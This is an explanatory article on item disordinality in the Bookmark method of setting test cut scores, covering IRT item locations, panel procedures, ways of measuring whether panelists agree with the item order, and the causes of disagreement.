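# Item disordinality: when expert panels disagree with the measured difficulty order of test items

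## How a Bookmark panel sets a cut score from ordered items

Item disordinality occurs when the experts who set a test's passing score disagree with the difficulty order of the items they are given. It arises in the Bookmark method, which Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced in 1996 and which spread quickly through American school testing. Experts work through a booklet of items ordered from easiest to hardest by examinees' actual results, and mark the place where someone who only just deserves to pass would begin to get items wrong. *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006) reports that 31 US states had used the method by 2003. Health researchers have since used it too. In *Defining chronic pain impact levels*, a panel of patients and a panel of clinicians placed the bookmarks.

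A cut score, such as a passing score, is a point on the ability scale that separates two performance levels. The expert panelists (called "judges" in older texts) recommend a cut score, which a state board of education or a licensing agency then adopts, adjusts or rejects. According to Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, measurement theorists now think of a panel as turning a policy, such as a written description of "proficient" work, into a number, rather than searching for a boundary that already exists. Nobody can check that number against a true value, so its credibility depends heavily on whether the panelists understood the procedure and accepted its materials, including the order of the items.

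### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The order comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that place examinees' ability and items' difficulty on one scale and give the probability of success from both. The simplest is the Rasch model. For an examinee of ability θ and an item of difficulty b,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

An examinee whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The scale is measured in logits, and the chance rises to 73% when ability is one logit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two logits above. In this model, all item curves have the same shape and differ only in their position along the scale.

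The two-parameter model drops that restriction. It gives each item a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the item separates examinees just below its difficulty from those just above it:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The chance of success rises steeply around b when a is large, and gradually over a wide range of ability when a is small. A three-parameter model also accounts for correct guesses on multiple-choice items, but the Bookmark method's developers set the guessing term to zero when they locate items, which leaves the two-parameter formula.

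To put items in a single file, one needs a single number for each. Test developers get it by choosing a response probability (RP), usually 0.50 or 0.67, and asking what ability gives an examinee exactly that chance on the item. Setting P equal to RP and rearranging gives RP/(1 − RP) = e^(a(θ − b)). Taking logarithms and solving for θ yields the item location:

location = b + ln(RP/(1 − RP)) / a.

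At RP 0.50 the logarithm is zero and the location is simply b. At RP 0.67 it is 0.708, so every Rasch item moves up by 0.708 logits. In the two-parameter model the shift is 0.708 divided by a, and it is largest for the items that discriminate worst. (Some programs build a constant of 1.7 into the exponent, and the shift is then 0.708/(1.7a).)

Two invented items show an awkward consequence of dividing by a. Item A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.8. Item B is slightly more difficult, at 0.3, but has twice the discrimination, at 1.6. The last two columns give the same difficulties under the Rasch model, where a is 1 for both.

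| RP | A, two-parameter | B, two-parameter | A, Rasch | B, Rasch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| 0.80 | 1.73 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 1.69 |

Item A comes before item B in the booklet at an RP of 0.50 but after it at 0.67. The order switches at an RP of about 0.62. Under the Rasch model, raising the RP raises both locations by the same amount, so B stays 0.30 logits above A and the order does not change.

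Real booklets contain such pairs. Cizek and colleagues reprint the item statistics of a British reading test for 11-year-olds, whose booklet was ordered by b. The item on page 32 has a difficulty of 0.107 and very low discrimination, while the item on page 33 has a difficulty of 0.247 and discriminates well. At RP 0.67 their locations are 1.425 and 0.728, so the item on page 32 requires far more ability despite its lower b. Across a whole test the effect is usually milder. Lin reports a study by Beretvas (2004) that ordered items at response probabilities of one half, two thirds and four fifths, and the orders correlated at 0.93 to 0.99.

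No theory fixes the right RP. Kolstad (2018), in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping*, traces how the conventions changed in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US survey of what pupils know. Its analysts began with 0.80, reasoning that a person who has mastered a task should succeed at it most of the time. When too few mathematics items reached the top level under that rule, they lowered the value to 0.65, and the survey's governing board later chose 0.50 for its sample items for much the same reason. The technical argument for an RP of two thirds is that a correct answer gives the most statistical information at that point. Kolstad objects that counting the information from wrong answers as well moves the best value back towards 0.50.

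### The booklet and the three rounds

Lin describes a panel of at least 18 members, who sit in small groups of five to seven. They first learn what the test is for and what each performance level means, take the test themselves, and study the scoring rules. They then open the ordered item booklet, which presents one item per page, from lowest to highest location. An item worth several points appears once for each point, at the ability level where an examinee has the chosen probability of earning at least that many points. For every page, the panelists note what the item measures and why it is harder than the ones before it, which assumes that it is harder.

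In the first round, each panelist works alone and places a bookmark for the borderline examinee, someone who only just belongs in the higher of two performance levels. At RP 0.67, this person should have at least a two-thirds chance of success on each item before the bookmark and a lower chance on the items after it. In the second round, panelists copy their tablemates' bookmarks into their own booklets, discuss the items between the first bookmark and the last, and again decide independently. Before the third round, the whole panel sees impact data, the percentage of examinees who would land in each performance level under the current cut score. After a general discussion, everyone places a final bookmark. The median of these placements determines the page, and the location of the last item before that bookmark becomes the cut score.

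Panelists can move their bookmarks a long way between rounds, as they did at a session in South Carolina. Data Recognition Corporation's *Reading Grade 3 Standard Setting Report* (2017) describes 25 panelists at five tables with a booklet of 49 reading items, which the company had ordered with the Rasch model at RP 0.50. State law required schools to hold back third-graders who scored in the lowest level. Facilitators asked panelists to mark the last item that 50 out of 100 pupils just above that level would answer correctly. The median of the table medians was page 12 in the first round, page 10 in the second and page 6 in the third. Individual bookmarks ranged from page 2 to page 16 at first and from page 5 to page 11 at the end. The recommended cut score, −1.55 logits, put 5.3% of pupils in the lowest level.

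Those page numbers are a poor guide to how much the standard changed. The items on pages 12 and 10 are only about 0.01 logits apart, so the second round barely changed the cut score. Moving from page 10 to page 6 lowered it by 0.31 logits. By then the panelists had seen the impact data and heard every other table's reasons, and the record does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

A bookmark's page number is also not the number of correct answers needed to pass. AQA's *Awarding Objective Test Papers* (2008), a review of methods by an English examination board, warns that a bookmark on page 20 does not mean a pass mark of 20. In the British reading test, none of the twelve panelists placed a bookmark beyond page 6 of the 50-page booklet, yet their average cut score corresponded to about 15 points out of 50, because an examinee of that ability still gains points on harder items.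 The page order in this booklet also did not fully match the item locations. The item on page 6 had a lower location at RP 0.67 than the item on page 5, so the seven panelists who chose page 6 ended up with a slightly lower cut score (−1.517) than the three who chose page 5 (−1.492).

### Why the items come in order

The older and better-known Angoff method asks panelists to estimate, for every item, what proportion of borderline examinees would answer it correctly. AQA calculated that one set of its science examinations would have required 1,728 such estimates from each panelist. The estimates are also not very accurate. Lin cites earlier research in which panelists overestimated how examinees would do on difficult items and underestimated how they would do on easy ones. AQA cites a 2002 experiment by Clauser, Swanson and Harik in which training made judges more consistent with one another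 but hardly improved their ability to rank items by difficulty.

Lewis, Mitzel and Green stopped asking panelists to judge item difficulty. Examinees' results have already ranked the items, so panelists can think about content instead. In *The Mapmark Standard Setting Method*, which describes a later variant that Mitzel helped design, Schulz and Mitzel reduce the core of the task to dividing the booklet into items that a borderline examinee should have mastered and items that are too hard to expect of that person. Panelists still judge probability, but only for the pages where the split might fall. Cizek and colleagues compare the work to a classical psychophysics experiment in which a stimulus gradually grows stronger and the subject reports when they notice a difference.

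Limited evidence suggests that the simplification helps. Lin reports a comparison by Buckendahl and colleagues (2002) on a 69-item mathematics test, in which 12 teachers used a form of the Angoff method and 11 used a form of the Bookmark method. The average cut scores were similar, at 33.4 points for Angoff and 35.6 for Bookmark. The Bookmark teachers' cut scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points against 11.0, but with panels this small the difference in spread could easily be due to chance.

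### One switch from yes to no

The split into two groups works only if there is a single place to split. Suppose a panelist has in mind a borderline examinee of ability θ* and asks at each page whether this person would have at least the chosen probability of success. In the model, the answer is yes exactly when θ* is at or above the item's location. Since locations rise from page to page, the answers are yes up to some page and no after it, and the bookmark goes where they change. This single switch occurs in the panelist's judgments of probability. Real answer sheets do not show it, because an examinee with a two-thirds chance on an item still misses it a third of the time.

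The method also depends on the panelist agreeing with the booklet's order of difficulty. Suppose she judges that the borderline examinee has mastered the items on pages 11, 12 and 14 but not those on pages 13, 15 and 16. To her, the item on page 13 is harder than its position implies, or the one on page 14 is easier. She can put the bookmark after page 12 and leave out an item she considers mastered, or put it after page 14 and include one she considers unmastered. The instructions do not settle the choice, and the two placements can give different cut scores. Even a panelist with perfect judgment can produce this pattern if the booklet is ordered by b and the bookmark question uses RP 0.67. In the British test, an examinee of ability 1.0 has at least a 0.67 chance of answering the item on page 33 correctly, but not the one on page 32.

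Skaggs and Tessema (2001), whom Lin quotes, define item disordinality as "the disagreement among judges on the ordering of the items in the booklet". The term is also used more broadly for panelists' disagreement with the empirical order, which ranks items by location using the results of a particular set of test takers, the calibration population. Disagreement among panelists always implies disagreement with the booklet, because if two panelists would order the items differently, at most one of them can agree with it. But panelists can also agree unanimously on an order that differs from the booklet's, so a measure of agreement among them could be high even though they all disagree with the booklet. Lewis and Green, two of the method's developers, described item disordinality in 1997 as an outstanding issue in virtually every application.

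## How to find out whether panelists agree with the item order

A Bookmark session can end without anyone knowing what the panelists thought of the item order. Each panelist submits a page number, and two people who would arrange the items quite differently may still choose the same page. Organizers usually report a standard error for the cut score, calculated from the differences between tables. Lin puts it at 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations of the ability scale in the developers' own sessions. That is small, but it measures agreement about the cut score, not the item order. NCME's *Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) quotes professional testing standards that call for the level of agreement experts reached. An organizer could meet that requirement by reporting the standard error, without ever asking panelists about the order.

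Organizers need a separate step to find out whether panelists agree with the item order. They can ask panelists their opinion of the order, record objections to particular items, have panelists rank the items, or fit a statistical model to the panelists' ratings.

### Exit surveys and interviews

Lewis and Green made the broadest claim about how common item disordinality is, saying in 1997 that it was an outstanding issue in virtually all applications of their method. The claim deserves some weight because developers have little reason to exaggerate a flaw in their own method. But the method was a year old, and Lin's account of the remark gives no count of panels, panelists or disputed items.

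Lin gives figures for one panel, which set the standard for Alaska's high school exit exam, from a 2001 report by the testing company CTB/McGraw-Hill. In a survey of the panelists, 15% generally or somewhat disagreed with the item order and 14% were neutral. If everyone answered, about 71% agreed to some degree. Yet 88% said they would defend the cut scores. Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of the panel said they would defend cut scores based on an order they had not endorsed. Asking panelists whether they would defend the cut scores is therefore a poor way to find out whether they agree with the item order.

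Asking panelists directly whether they agree with the item order gives only coarse information. A panelist who disputes three pages out of sixty may well tick "agree", while another who feels strongly about a single page ticks "disagree". The Alaska percentages also don't show whether the dissenters objected to the same items. Organizers usually run these surveys at the end, after panelists have spent days discussing the items and hearing why each is harder than the last, so anyone who objected at first but later changed their mind counts as agreeing.

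Panelists may also misunderstand what they are judging. Lin notes that facilitators usually tell panelists that the items run from easy to hard but do not explain the statistical model behind the order. Baron, Sireci and Slater (2020), in *Evaluating Panelists' Understanding of Standard Setting Data*, surveyed eight panels of teachers who used the Bookmark method on an alternate assessment, a type of test for pupils with serious cognitive disabilities. Many of the teachers understood the data they saw, but others did not, and some read more into the panel's own statistics than those numbers represent. A similar misunderstanding could lead panelists to answer either "agree" or "disagree" on an exit survey. A second question, asking them to explain in their own words what the order shows, would help identify those answers.

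Interviews give panelists more room to explain. Hein and Skaggs (2009) used focus groups to ask panelists about their experience of two variants of the Bookmark method. *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* (Katz, 2019), a review for the testing organization ETS, summarizes that study and two others that used the same approach. Panelists had trouble with the wording of the performance descriptions and with picturing a group of barely qualified students. The summary does not mention the item order, but this is only weak evidence that panelists accepted it, because Katz covers all three studies in two sentences and lists the difficulties as examples.

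Interviews can uncover reasoning that page numbers don't show. In an earlier focus-group study, Ferdous and Plake (2005) grouped panelists by how high they had set their cut scores and compared what each group said. The panelists with the lowest cut scores reported thinking about the testing requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal school accountability law, and those with higher cut scores did not. An interviewer could use the same approach to learn whether a panelist who calls an item misplaced is talking about its difficulty or about something else, such as its importance.

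Katz points out that people in interviews and surveys can describe only the mental steps they are aware of. A panelist may be sure that one item is harder than another without knowing which feature of the item gave that impression, and will then offer whatever reason sounds sensible. Interviews are therefore a good way to collect objections but a less reliable way to explain them.

### Objections to particular items

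Asking panelists about each item in turn gives a more precise record. A facilitator could add a box for "I don't think it's harder" to the form where panelists note why each item is harder than the last. The completed forms would show which items are disputed and how many panelists dispute each one.

Panelists do raise such objections when they have the chance. AQA describes two trials of the Bookmark method with its own item writers and examiners. The first used a general studies paper that 1,300 candidates had taken in June 2003, and the second used a science test from November 2004 with results from 10,000 candidates. In both, participants struggled to accept that some items were harder for candidates than the items before them. AQA concluded that the method's main attraction, that panelists need not think about relative difficulty, "was not fully realised". AQA does not report how many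 items were in dispute.

Skaggs and Tessema (2001) studied what happens to disagreements about item order when panelists discuss them. Lewis and Green had recommended a thorough discussion of what each item measures and what makes it more difficult than the one before. According to Lin, these discussions did not completely resolve the disagreement in Skaggs and Tessema's study. Lin does not give the size of the panel or the number of items, so the remaining disagreement might have concerned one item or a whole stretch of the booklet. A facilitator can find out which by collecting the marks privately both before and after the discussion. With only the later marks, the facilitator could not distinguish panelists who never objected from those who gave in to a persuasive colleague.

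The organizer can also look for disagreement without waiting for a panelist to object, by comparing panelists' estimates with the data. AQA describes a proposal by MacCann and Stanley for the Angoff method, in which the organizer compares the panelists' average estimate for each item with the probability from the Rasch model and flags large gaps. AQA illustrates this with ten items, and five of them show both how the flag is useful and where it is weak. The two rank columns below come from sorting all ten items by each set of estimates, with 1 as the easiest.

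| Item | Judges' estimate | Rasch estimate | Gap | Judges' rank | Rasch rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.55 | +0.35 | 4 | 10 |
| 11 | 0.73 | 0.60 | +0.13 | 9 (tied) | 9 |
| 18 | 0.78 | 0.64 | +0.14 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.72 | +0.13 | 6 (tied) | 7 |
| 17 | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.01 | 9 (tied) | 6 |

The flag works for item 16, which was the hardest of the ten but which the judges thought easier than six of the others. Items 11, 18 and 12 also have noticeable gaps, but the judges overestimated how easy all three were by the same amount, so they put them in the right order relative to one another. A search for large gaps would miss item 17, which has almost none. The judges placed it level with item 11 as the hardest of the ten, but candidates found it easier than items 11, 12, 16 and 18. It is out of order because its estimate was right and the estimates for those four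 items were too high. Gaps between estimates and data measure how well judges know the level of difficulty, but checking the order requires comparing items with one another.

### Ranking the items before seeing the booklet

Surveys, interviews and objections share a weakness because the panelists have already seen the booklet. A panelist with no firm view about two neighbouring items will tend to accept the printed order and may find reasons for it, particularly since the task asks for reasons. A blind ranking avoids this problem. After taking the test but before opening the booklet, each panelist works alone to arrange a sample of the items from easiest to hardest.

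Experts have also judged the difficulty of questions to keep pass marks equivalent from one examination session to the next. *Standard maintaining by expert judgement using the rank ordering method* describes a trial of this on two vocational qualifications, in which experts compared multiple-choice questions from different sessions.

Kendall's tau is a convenient way to compare a blind ranking with the booklet. It looks at every possible pair of items and counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order:

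tau = 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs ÷ all pairs).

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. Unrelated rankings average 0.

Suppose six items appear in the booklet in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Panelist A, ranking them blind, puts them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6. Panelist B's order is 3, 1, 2, 6, 4, 5. The six items form 15 pairs.

| Comparison | Reversed pairs | Number | Tau |
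| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A with the booklet | 3–4 | 1 | 1 − 2/15 = 0.87 |
| B with the booklet | 1–3, 2–3, 4–6, 5–6 | 4 | 1 − 8/15 = 0.47 |
| A with B | 1–3, 2–3, 3–4, 4–6, 5–6 | 5 | 1 − 10/15 = 0.33 |

A and B each agree with the booklet better than they agree with each other, because they reverse different pairs of items. Two panelists who reverse the same pair agree with each other about that pair. Because A and B share no reversed pair, their disagreements with the booklet add up, and they disagree with each other on five pairs (1 + 4).

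If panelist C, who gives exactly the same order as B, replaces A, then B and C have a tau of 1.00 with each other, and each has a tau of 0.47 with the booklet. An organizer who measured only agreement between panelists would miss that both disagree with the booklet. An organizer who measured only agreement with the booklet would see the same 0.47 for B in both panels and miss that C gave the same order as B. Only B gives this order in the first panel, so it may be a personal misjudgment. In the second, two people working separately arrived at the same order, which suggests that they share some reason for it.

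Two panelists who are both close to the booklet must be fairly close to each other. If each reverses one pair, for example, they differ on at most two pairs, so the tau between them is at least 0.73. In general, the tau between two panelists is at least the sum of their taus with the booklet, minus 1. But panelists who are close to each other can both be far from the booklet, as B and C show.

Averaging the panelists' rankings before comparing them with the booklet hides how much each panelist disagrees with the booklet and with the others. The average of A's and B's ranks reverses only one pair, items 5 and 6, and leaves items 2 and 3 tied, so it looks almost like the booklet order even though B's ranking is far from it. Calculating tau separately between each panelist and the booklet, and between each pair of panelists, keeps these differences visible.

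Six items keep the example short but are too few for a real check. Of the 720 possible orders of six items, 98 reverse four pairs or fewer, so someone ranking at random would do at least as well as B about 14% of the time. With 20 items, tau for random rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a score of 0.47 would be nearly three standard deviations above zero.

Tau also gives every reversal the same weight. Reversing two items of almost equal difficulty, like those on pages 10 and 12 of the South Carolina booklet, lowers a panelist's tau as much as reversing two items a full logit apart. Organizers would do better to choose items with clearly different locations for the ranking, or to leave near-ties out of the count.

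Where a reversal occurs can matter more than the number of reversals. If the bookmark belongs between items 3 and 4, B agrees with the booklet on which three items are easier and disputes only the order within each half, despite a tau of only 0.47. A has a much higher tau, but the one pair A reverses is items 3 and 4, which are on either side of the bookmark. An organizer should therefore list the reversed pairs along with tau and check which of them straddle the likely cut.

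Panelists can rank the items blind, then open the booklet and record any objections privately. The blind ranking alone does not show whether they would object to the booklet's order. A panelist may rank item 4 as easier than item 3, then see the results and immediately agree that pupils would find item 4 harder. Since training barely improves experts' ranking of items, a low tau may reflect both settled disagreement and errors that panelists would correct after seeing the data. The private objections would distinguish the two.

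### Rasch analysis of the panelists' ratings

The Rasch model can also describe the panelists. In many-facet Rasch analysis, the ratings depend on several "facets" at once, such as who gave the rating, which item it concerned and in which round. Engelhard, in *Evaluating Bookmark Judgments* (2007), applies it to bookmark data by treating each bookmark as a set of ratings. Items before the first bookmark get performance level 1, items between the first and second get level 2, and so on. The model is

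ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = b − d − w − t(k).

P(k) is the probability that a panelist puts an item in level k in a given round, and P(k−1) is the probability that they put it in the level below. The term b stands for the panelist's general tendency to choose high or low levels, d for the item's judged difficulty, and w for the round. The last term, t(k), is the threshold for level k, which Engelhard uses as the cut score.

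Engelhard's worked example uses data from Ferdous and Plake (2007), in which six panelists assigned levels 1 to 4 to five items. The items' average levels ran from 1.00 to 3.67. The panelists' averages ran from 1.60 for the most lenient to 2.80 for the strictest. Panelists gave the same rating 48.0% of the time, against the 39.6% that the model predicted. Ferdous and Plake's index gave 64% agreement for the same ratings. Engelhard attributes the difference to item 1, which every panelist put in level 1 and which he says his percentage leaves out.

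That explanation does not quite fit the numbers. Six panelists form 15 pairs, so four items would give 60 comparisons, and no whole number of agreements out of 60 comes to 48.0%. All five items would give 75 comparisons, and 36 agreements out of 75 is 48.0%. If item 1 was included, agreement on the other four items was only 21 out of 60, or 35%. With only 30 ratings in total, the case is best read as a demonstration of the calculation.

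Bookmarks alone cannot reveal whether panelists disagree with the item order. They produce ratings in blocks, so a panelist's levels can only stay the same or rise from page to page. Someone who is sure that page 14 is easier than page 13 has no way to give page 14 a lower level. The model's estimates of judged difficulty will therefore follow the booklet's order, apart from ties, whatever the panelists think. The analysis can still reveal that one panelist is stricter than another.

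The model is much more useful when panelists rate every item separately. In Engelhard and Stone (1998), *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings Obtained from Standard-Setting Judges*, nine judges rated each of 213 multiple-choice items on a certification exam for nurses, and the analysis suggested that they differed significantly about which items were essential. Such ratings can differ from the booklet's order. The model assigns each item a single difficulty for all panelists, so it predicts a panelist's ratings badly if that panelist has a different order in mind. Outfit, the average squared size of these prediction errors, should be close to 1, and much higher values mark surprising ratings.

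The organizer still has to look at the right outfit figure. In *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments*, Engelhard (2008) analyzed three rounds of ratings by 21 panelists for a Michigan third-grade mathematics test. The highest outfit, 3.00, occurred in the first round at the "apprentice" level. That figure concerns the use of a performance level and does not show which items, if any, the panelists would have moved. Discussion did not always reduce the uncertainty either, as the standard error of the highest cut score grew from 0.15 in the first round to 0.25 in the third.

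To detect disordinality, the organizer needs outfit figures for each panelist and each item, and a comparison of the judged difficulties with the empirical locations. Outfit alone would miss panelists like B and C. If a whole panel rated the items in B's order, the model's difficulty estimates would follow that order and every panelist would fit the model well. Only the comparison with the examinees' results would show that the panel disagreed with the booklet.

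## Why experts' order and the empirical order differ

Panelists may dispute an item's place in the booklet for several reasons, each of which leaves its own pattern in the disputes. They may be wrong about how hard the item is. They may teach pupils who followed a different curriculum from most of the examinees. The item may be hard because of its wording or some other feature unrelated to the skill, and the panelists may overlook that feature. Or the empirical order may be unreliable at that point, so that another sample of examinees or another statistical model would have reversed the items.

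### Misjudged difficulty

Experts estimate difficulty poorly even with a lot of help. For *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (1983), Bejar trained four ETS test developers, with 3 to 20 years' experience, to estimate the difficulty of items on a multiple-choice written English test. In three three-hour sessions, they estimated each item's difficulty, discussed it, estimated again and then saw its real difficulty, measured with nearly 2,000 students. Their combined estimates correlated below 0.50 with the real difficulties. Bejar then held four more sessions on particular kinds of grammatical error and gave the experts a table of the average difficulty of each kind.

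On two final sets of 50 items, the experts' ratings agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.91, partly because they discussed each item before rating it and all used the same table. But their ratings correlated below 0.50 with the measured difficulties, well short of the 0.80 or so that Bejar thought necessary to replace trials on real students. Bejar chose 0.80 because difficulties measured on two occasions correlate at about that level. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, an expert who knew every item's true difficulty would correlate at about 0.89, the square root of 0.80, with the difficulties from one occasion. Instability in the measurements therefore explains only a small part of why the experts' correlation was so low.

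Teachers do not estimate item difficulty much better for students they know. In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would perform on a 50-item science test. The estimates were not very accurate for the students as a whole and worse for borderline students, the group that a Bookmark panelist has to imagine.

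Goodwin (1999), in *Relations between observed item difficulty levels and Angoff minimum passing levels*, did not find borderline examinees harder to judge than examinees as a whole. Experts' estimates correlated at 0.55 with the actual results of the borderline group and at 0.51 with those of all examinees. The experts overestimated the proportion of correct answers for the whole group by 0.12 on average, while Goodwin counted 61% of their estimates for the borderline group as accurate. Even so, if two sets of values follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, the share of item pairs in opposite order is arccos(r)/π, which would be 31% for a correlation of 0.55.

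A handful of examinees can do better. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, cites a finding by Benton that results from fewer than ten examinees can track the difficulties in the full population more closely than expert judgment does. A rough calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose the proportions correct on a test's items average 0.6 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The results of n randomly chosen examinees then correlate with the true proportions at

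√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20/n)),

where 0.04 is the variance of the true proportions and 0.20/n is the average sampling variance. Nine examinees give a correlation of 0.80. Two give 0.53, about as good as Goodwin's experts.

Some experts do better than this. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023), eight clinical academics rated two 90-question papers that 358 final-year medical students had taken. Their average ratings correlated strongly with the success rates that a three-parameter model predicted. But averaging cancels many individual errors, and a Bookmark panelist who objects to the order relies on their own judgment, not an average. Accuracy also depends on the subject. Bejar cites earlier evidence that experts rank mathematics items accurately, and suggests that the mathematical operation largely determines how hard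 such an item is, while many more things affect the difficulty of a writing item.

### Experts who rank items directly

The experts in these studies judged each item separately, which may be an unnatural task. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, argue that people judge difficulty more accurately when they compare items. Comparing items is also closer to what panelists do when they dispute the order of a booklet.

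The Cambridge Assessment trial on two vocational qualifications put this to the test. Curcin, Black and Bramley (2009), in *Standard maintaining by expert judgment on multiple-choice tests*, sent experts packs of four multiple-choice questions, two from each of two exam sessions, on road transport or office administration. Between four and seven experts took part in each of four rounds. They put each pack in order of difficulty for candidates in general, without seeing any results. The researchers broke the rankings into paired comparisons and fitted a form of the Rasch model:

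ln(P / (1 − P)) = d₁ − d₂.

P is the probability that experts rank question 1 as harder than question 2, and d₁ and d₂ are the questions' judged difficulties. The table shows how well these judged difficulties and the initial Angoff estimates for the same papers matched candidates' results. A positive correlation means the experts tended to be right.

| Paper | Ranking | Angoff estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
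| Transport, September 2008 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Transport, December 2008, first round | −0.23 | 0.36 |
| Transport, December 2008, second round | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Transport, March 2009 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Administration, November 2008 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Administration, April 2009, first round | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Administration, April 2009, second round | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Administration, June 2009 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

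Rankings were more accurate than the Angoff estimates only for the June administration paper, and only slightly. The experts agreed with one another in every round, with reliabilities of 0.88 or 0.89, which the researchers think are probably somewhat too high. When the experts ranked the same paper again in a later round, the two sets of judgements correlated at 0.66 for both qualifications. The transport experts therefore had a fairly stable, shared idea of which questions were hard, but their rankings had almost no relation to candidates' results.

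Curcin and colleagues also checked whether experts did better when the two questions in a pack differed more in difficulty. Both questions came from the same session, so guessing which was harder would be right half the time. In their second round, the administration experts were right 54% of the time when the two success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, and 75% of the time when they differed by 40 points or more. The transport experts did no better when the differences were larger. In their first round, they were right 47% of the time even when the success rates were 30 to 64 points apart.

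The administration experts' pattern is typical of ordinary misjudgment. People who judge difficulty imperfectly mix up items of similar difficulty but usually order items correctly when their difficulties are far apart. Different people also misjudge different items, so a panel's objections are scattered, and many should disappear when panelists see the results. The transport experts do not fit this description. They agreed with one another more than they would have by guessing randomly, so they were responding consistently to something other than what made the questions hard for candidates.

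### Different curricula

What schools have taught can make an expert's order differ from the empirical order. Lin explains that examinees tend to do badly on items about topics their teachers did not cover, which moves those items towards the back of the booklet. A panelist who teaches the topic thoroughly will think that such an item comes too late. The method's developers recommend choosing panelists from different regions and from urban, suburban and rural communities, which makes some of this disagreement almost certain.

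Suppose a state has two districts of equal size. In the first, 80% of pupils answer item P correctly because their teachers covered the topic, and in the second only 40% do. Both districts teach the topic of item Q, and 65% of pupils in each answer it correctly. Statewide, 60% get P right and 65% get Q right, so the booklet puts Q before P. A panelist from the first district says that P is easier, while a panelist from the second agrees with the booklet, and both are right about their own pupils.

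In disputes of this kind, panelists with similar teaching backgrounds make the same objections, and the disputed items share a topic. The organizer can check whether a difference in curriculum explains an objection by calculating success rates separately for each group of schools. If P is easier than Q in the first district, the objection came from knowledge of a different curriculum. (Testing specialists use the term differential item functioning when examinees of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly.) If the order is the same in both districts, the panelist has probably misjudged the item. Impara and Plake's results suggest that such misjudgments will be common, because the teachers they studied were judging their own students and still did badly.

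### Difficulty that has little to do with the skill

An item's wording can also make it harder or easier than its subject matter suggests. Bejar gives two sentences about a rumor that mean the same thing, but the first nests its clauses, so a reader has to keep several unfinished thoughts in mind. Bejar expects an item built on the first to be harder. Understanding such a sentence may be part of the skill a writing test measures, but in a science question it would add difficulty without requiring more science. A panelist who knows the science may read the sentence easily and conclude that the item is out of place in the empirical order.

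A tempting wrong answer can have the same effect. Bejar's experts saw how often students in each fifth of the score range chose each option, and the average test score of the students who chose each wrong option. If these figures show that many of the stronger students chose the same wrong option, the item was probably tripping them up on something other than the main skill. Such an item usually discriminates poorly, and low discrimination moves it even later in a two-parameter booklet at RP 0.67.

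An earlier question in a test may give away part of the answer to a later one, but the panelists' booklet puts the items in a different order, so the two may be far apart. A panelist who sees the later item without its clue thinks it harder than it was for examinees. According to Lin, the form that panelists fill in lists each item's number in the original test, so anyone who suspects a clue can look up the questions around that item.

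The sign in all these cases is that several panelists, regardless of background, object to the same item and can point to a feature of it. This is not proof, because people are good at finding features after the fact. Systematic searches for such features have had only modest success. *Predicting item difficulty of science national curriculum tests* analyzes 216 items from tests for 11-year-olds in England, covering features such as topic, question type, depth of knowledge and language. Previous attempts of this kind rarely explained more than 25% of the variance in difficulty, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.50, about the same as Goodwin's experts achieved. A panelist with a neat reason for moving an item has therefore found, at best, one of many influences on its difficulty.

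### An uncertain order

Sometimes the disagreement is partly due to errors in the booklet's order, one source of which is sampling error. When half the examinees answer an item correctly, the standard error of its Rasch difficulty is roughly 2/√N logits, where N is the number of examinees. With 1,300 examinees it is 0.055, and the difference between two such items has a standard error of 0.078. Fifty items spread evenly over four logits are about 0.08 apart, so two neighbours with that true difference would appear in the wrong order about 15% of the time. With 10,000 examinees, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. AQA's two trials, whose participants struggled to accept the order, had almost exactly these numbers of candidates. Sampling error may explain some of the objections in the first trial but hardly any in the second.

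Item difficulties can differ between groups of examinees by more than sampling error. Bejar's correlation of 0.80 between difficulties on two occasions is far lower than sampling error alone would produce if both samples contained about 2,000 students. Much of the difference would then have to come from changes in the examinees or the testing conditions. A panelist who has a population other than the calibration population in mind may therefore reasonably expect a different order.

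IRT models assume that two examinees of equal ability have the same chance of answering an item correctly, however they did on the others. Reading tests can also break this assumption, because a pupil who misunderstands a passage may miss every question about it. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* (2007) notes that, according to the literature, such dependence biases the model's estimates. The choice of model, like the choice of RP, can change the empirical order.

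If panelists dispute the empirical order because it is uncertain, the items they dispute should have nearly equal locations or change places when the organizer uses another model or RP. Panelists should have few complaints about the other items.

### Skaggs's comparison of three models

Skaggs (2007) checked this prediction with data from a Bookmark session on a reading test. The test's items were grouped by passage, and the organizers had used the Rasch model to order the booklet. The panelists disagreed about the correct order. The descriptions of the passing standard reflected the difficulty of the passages as well as the items.

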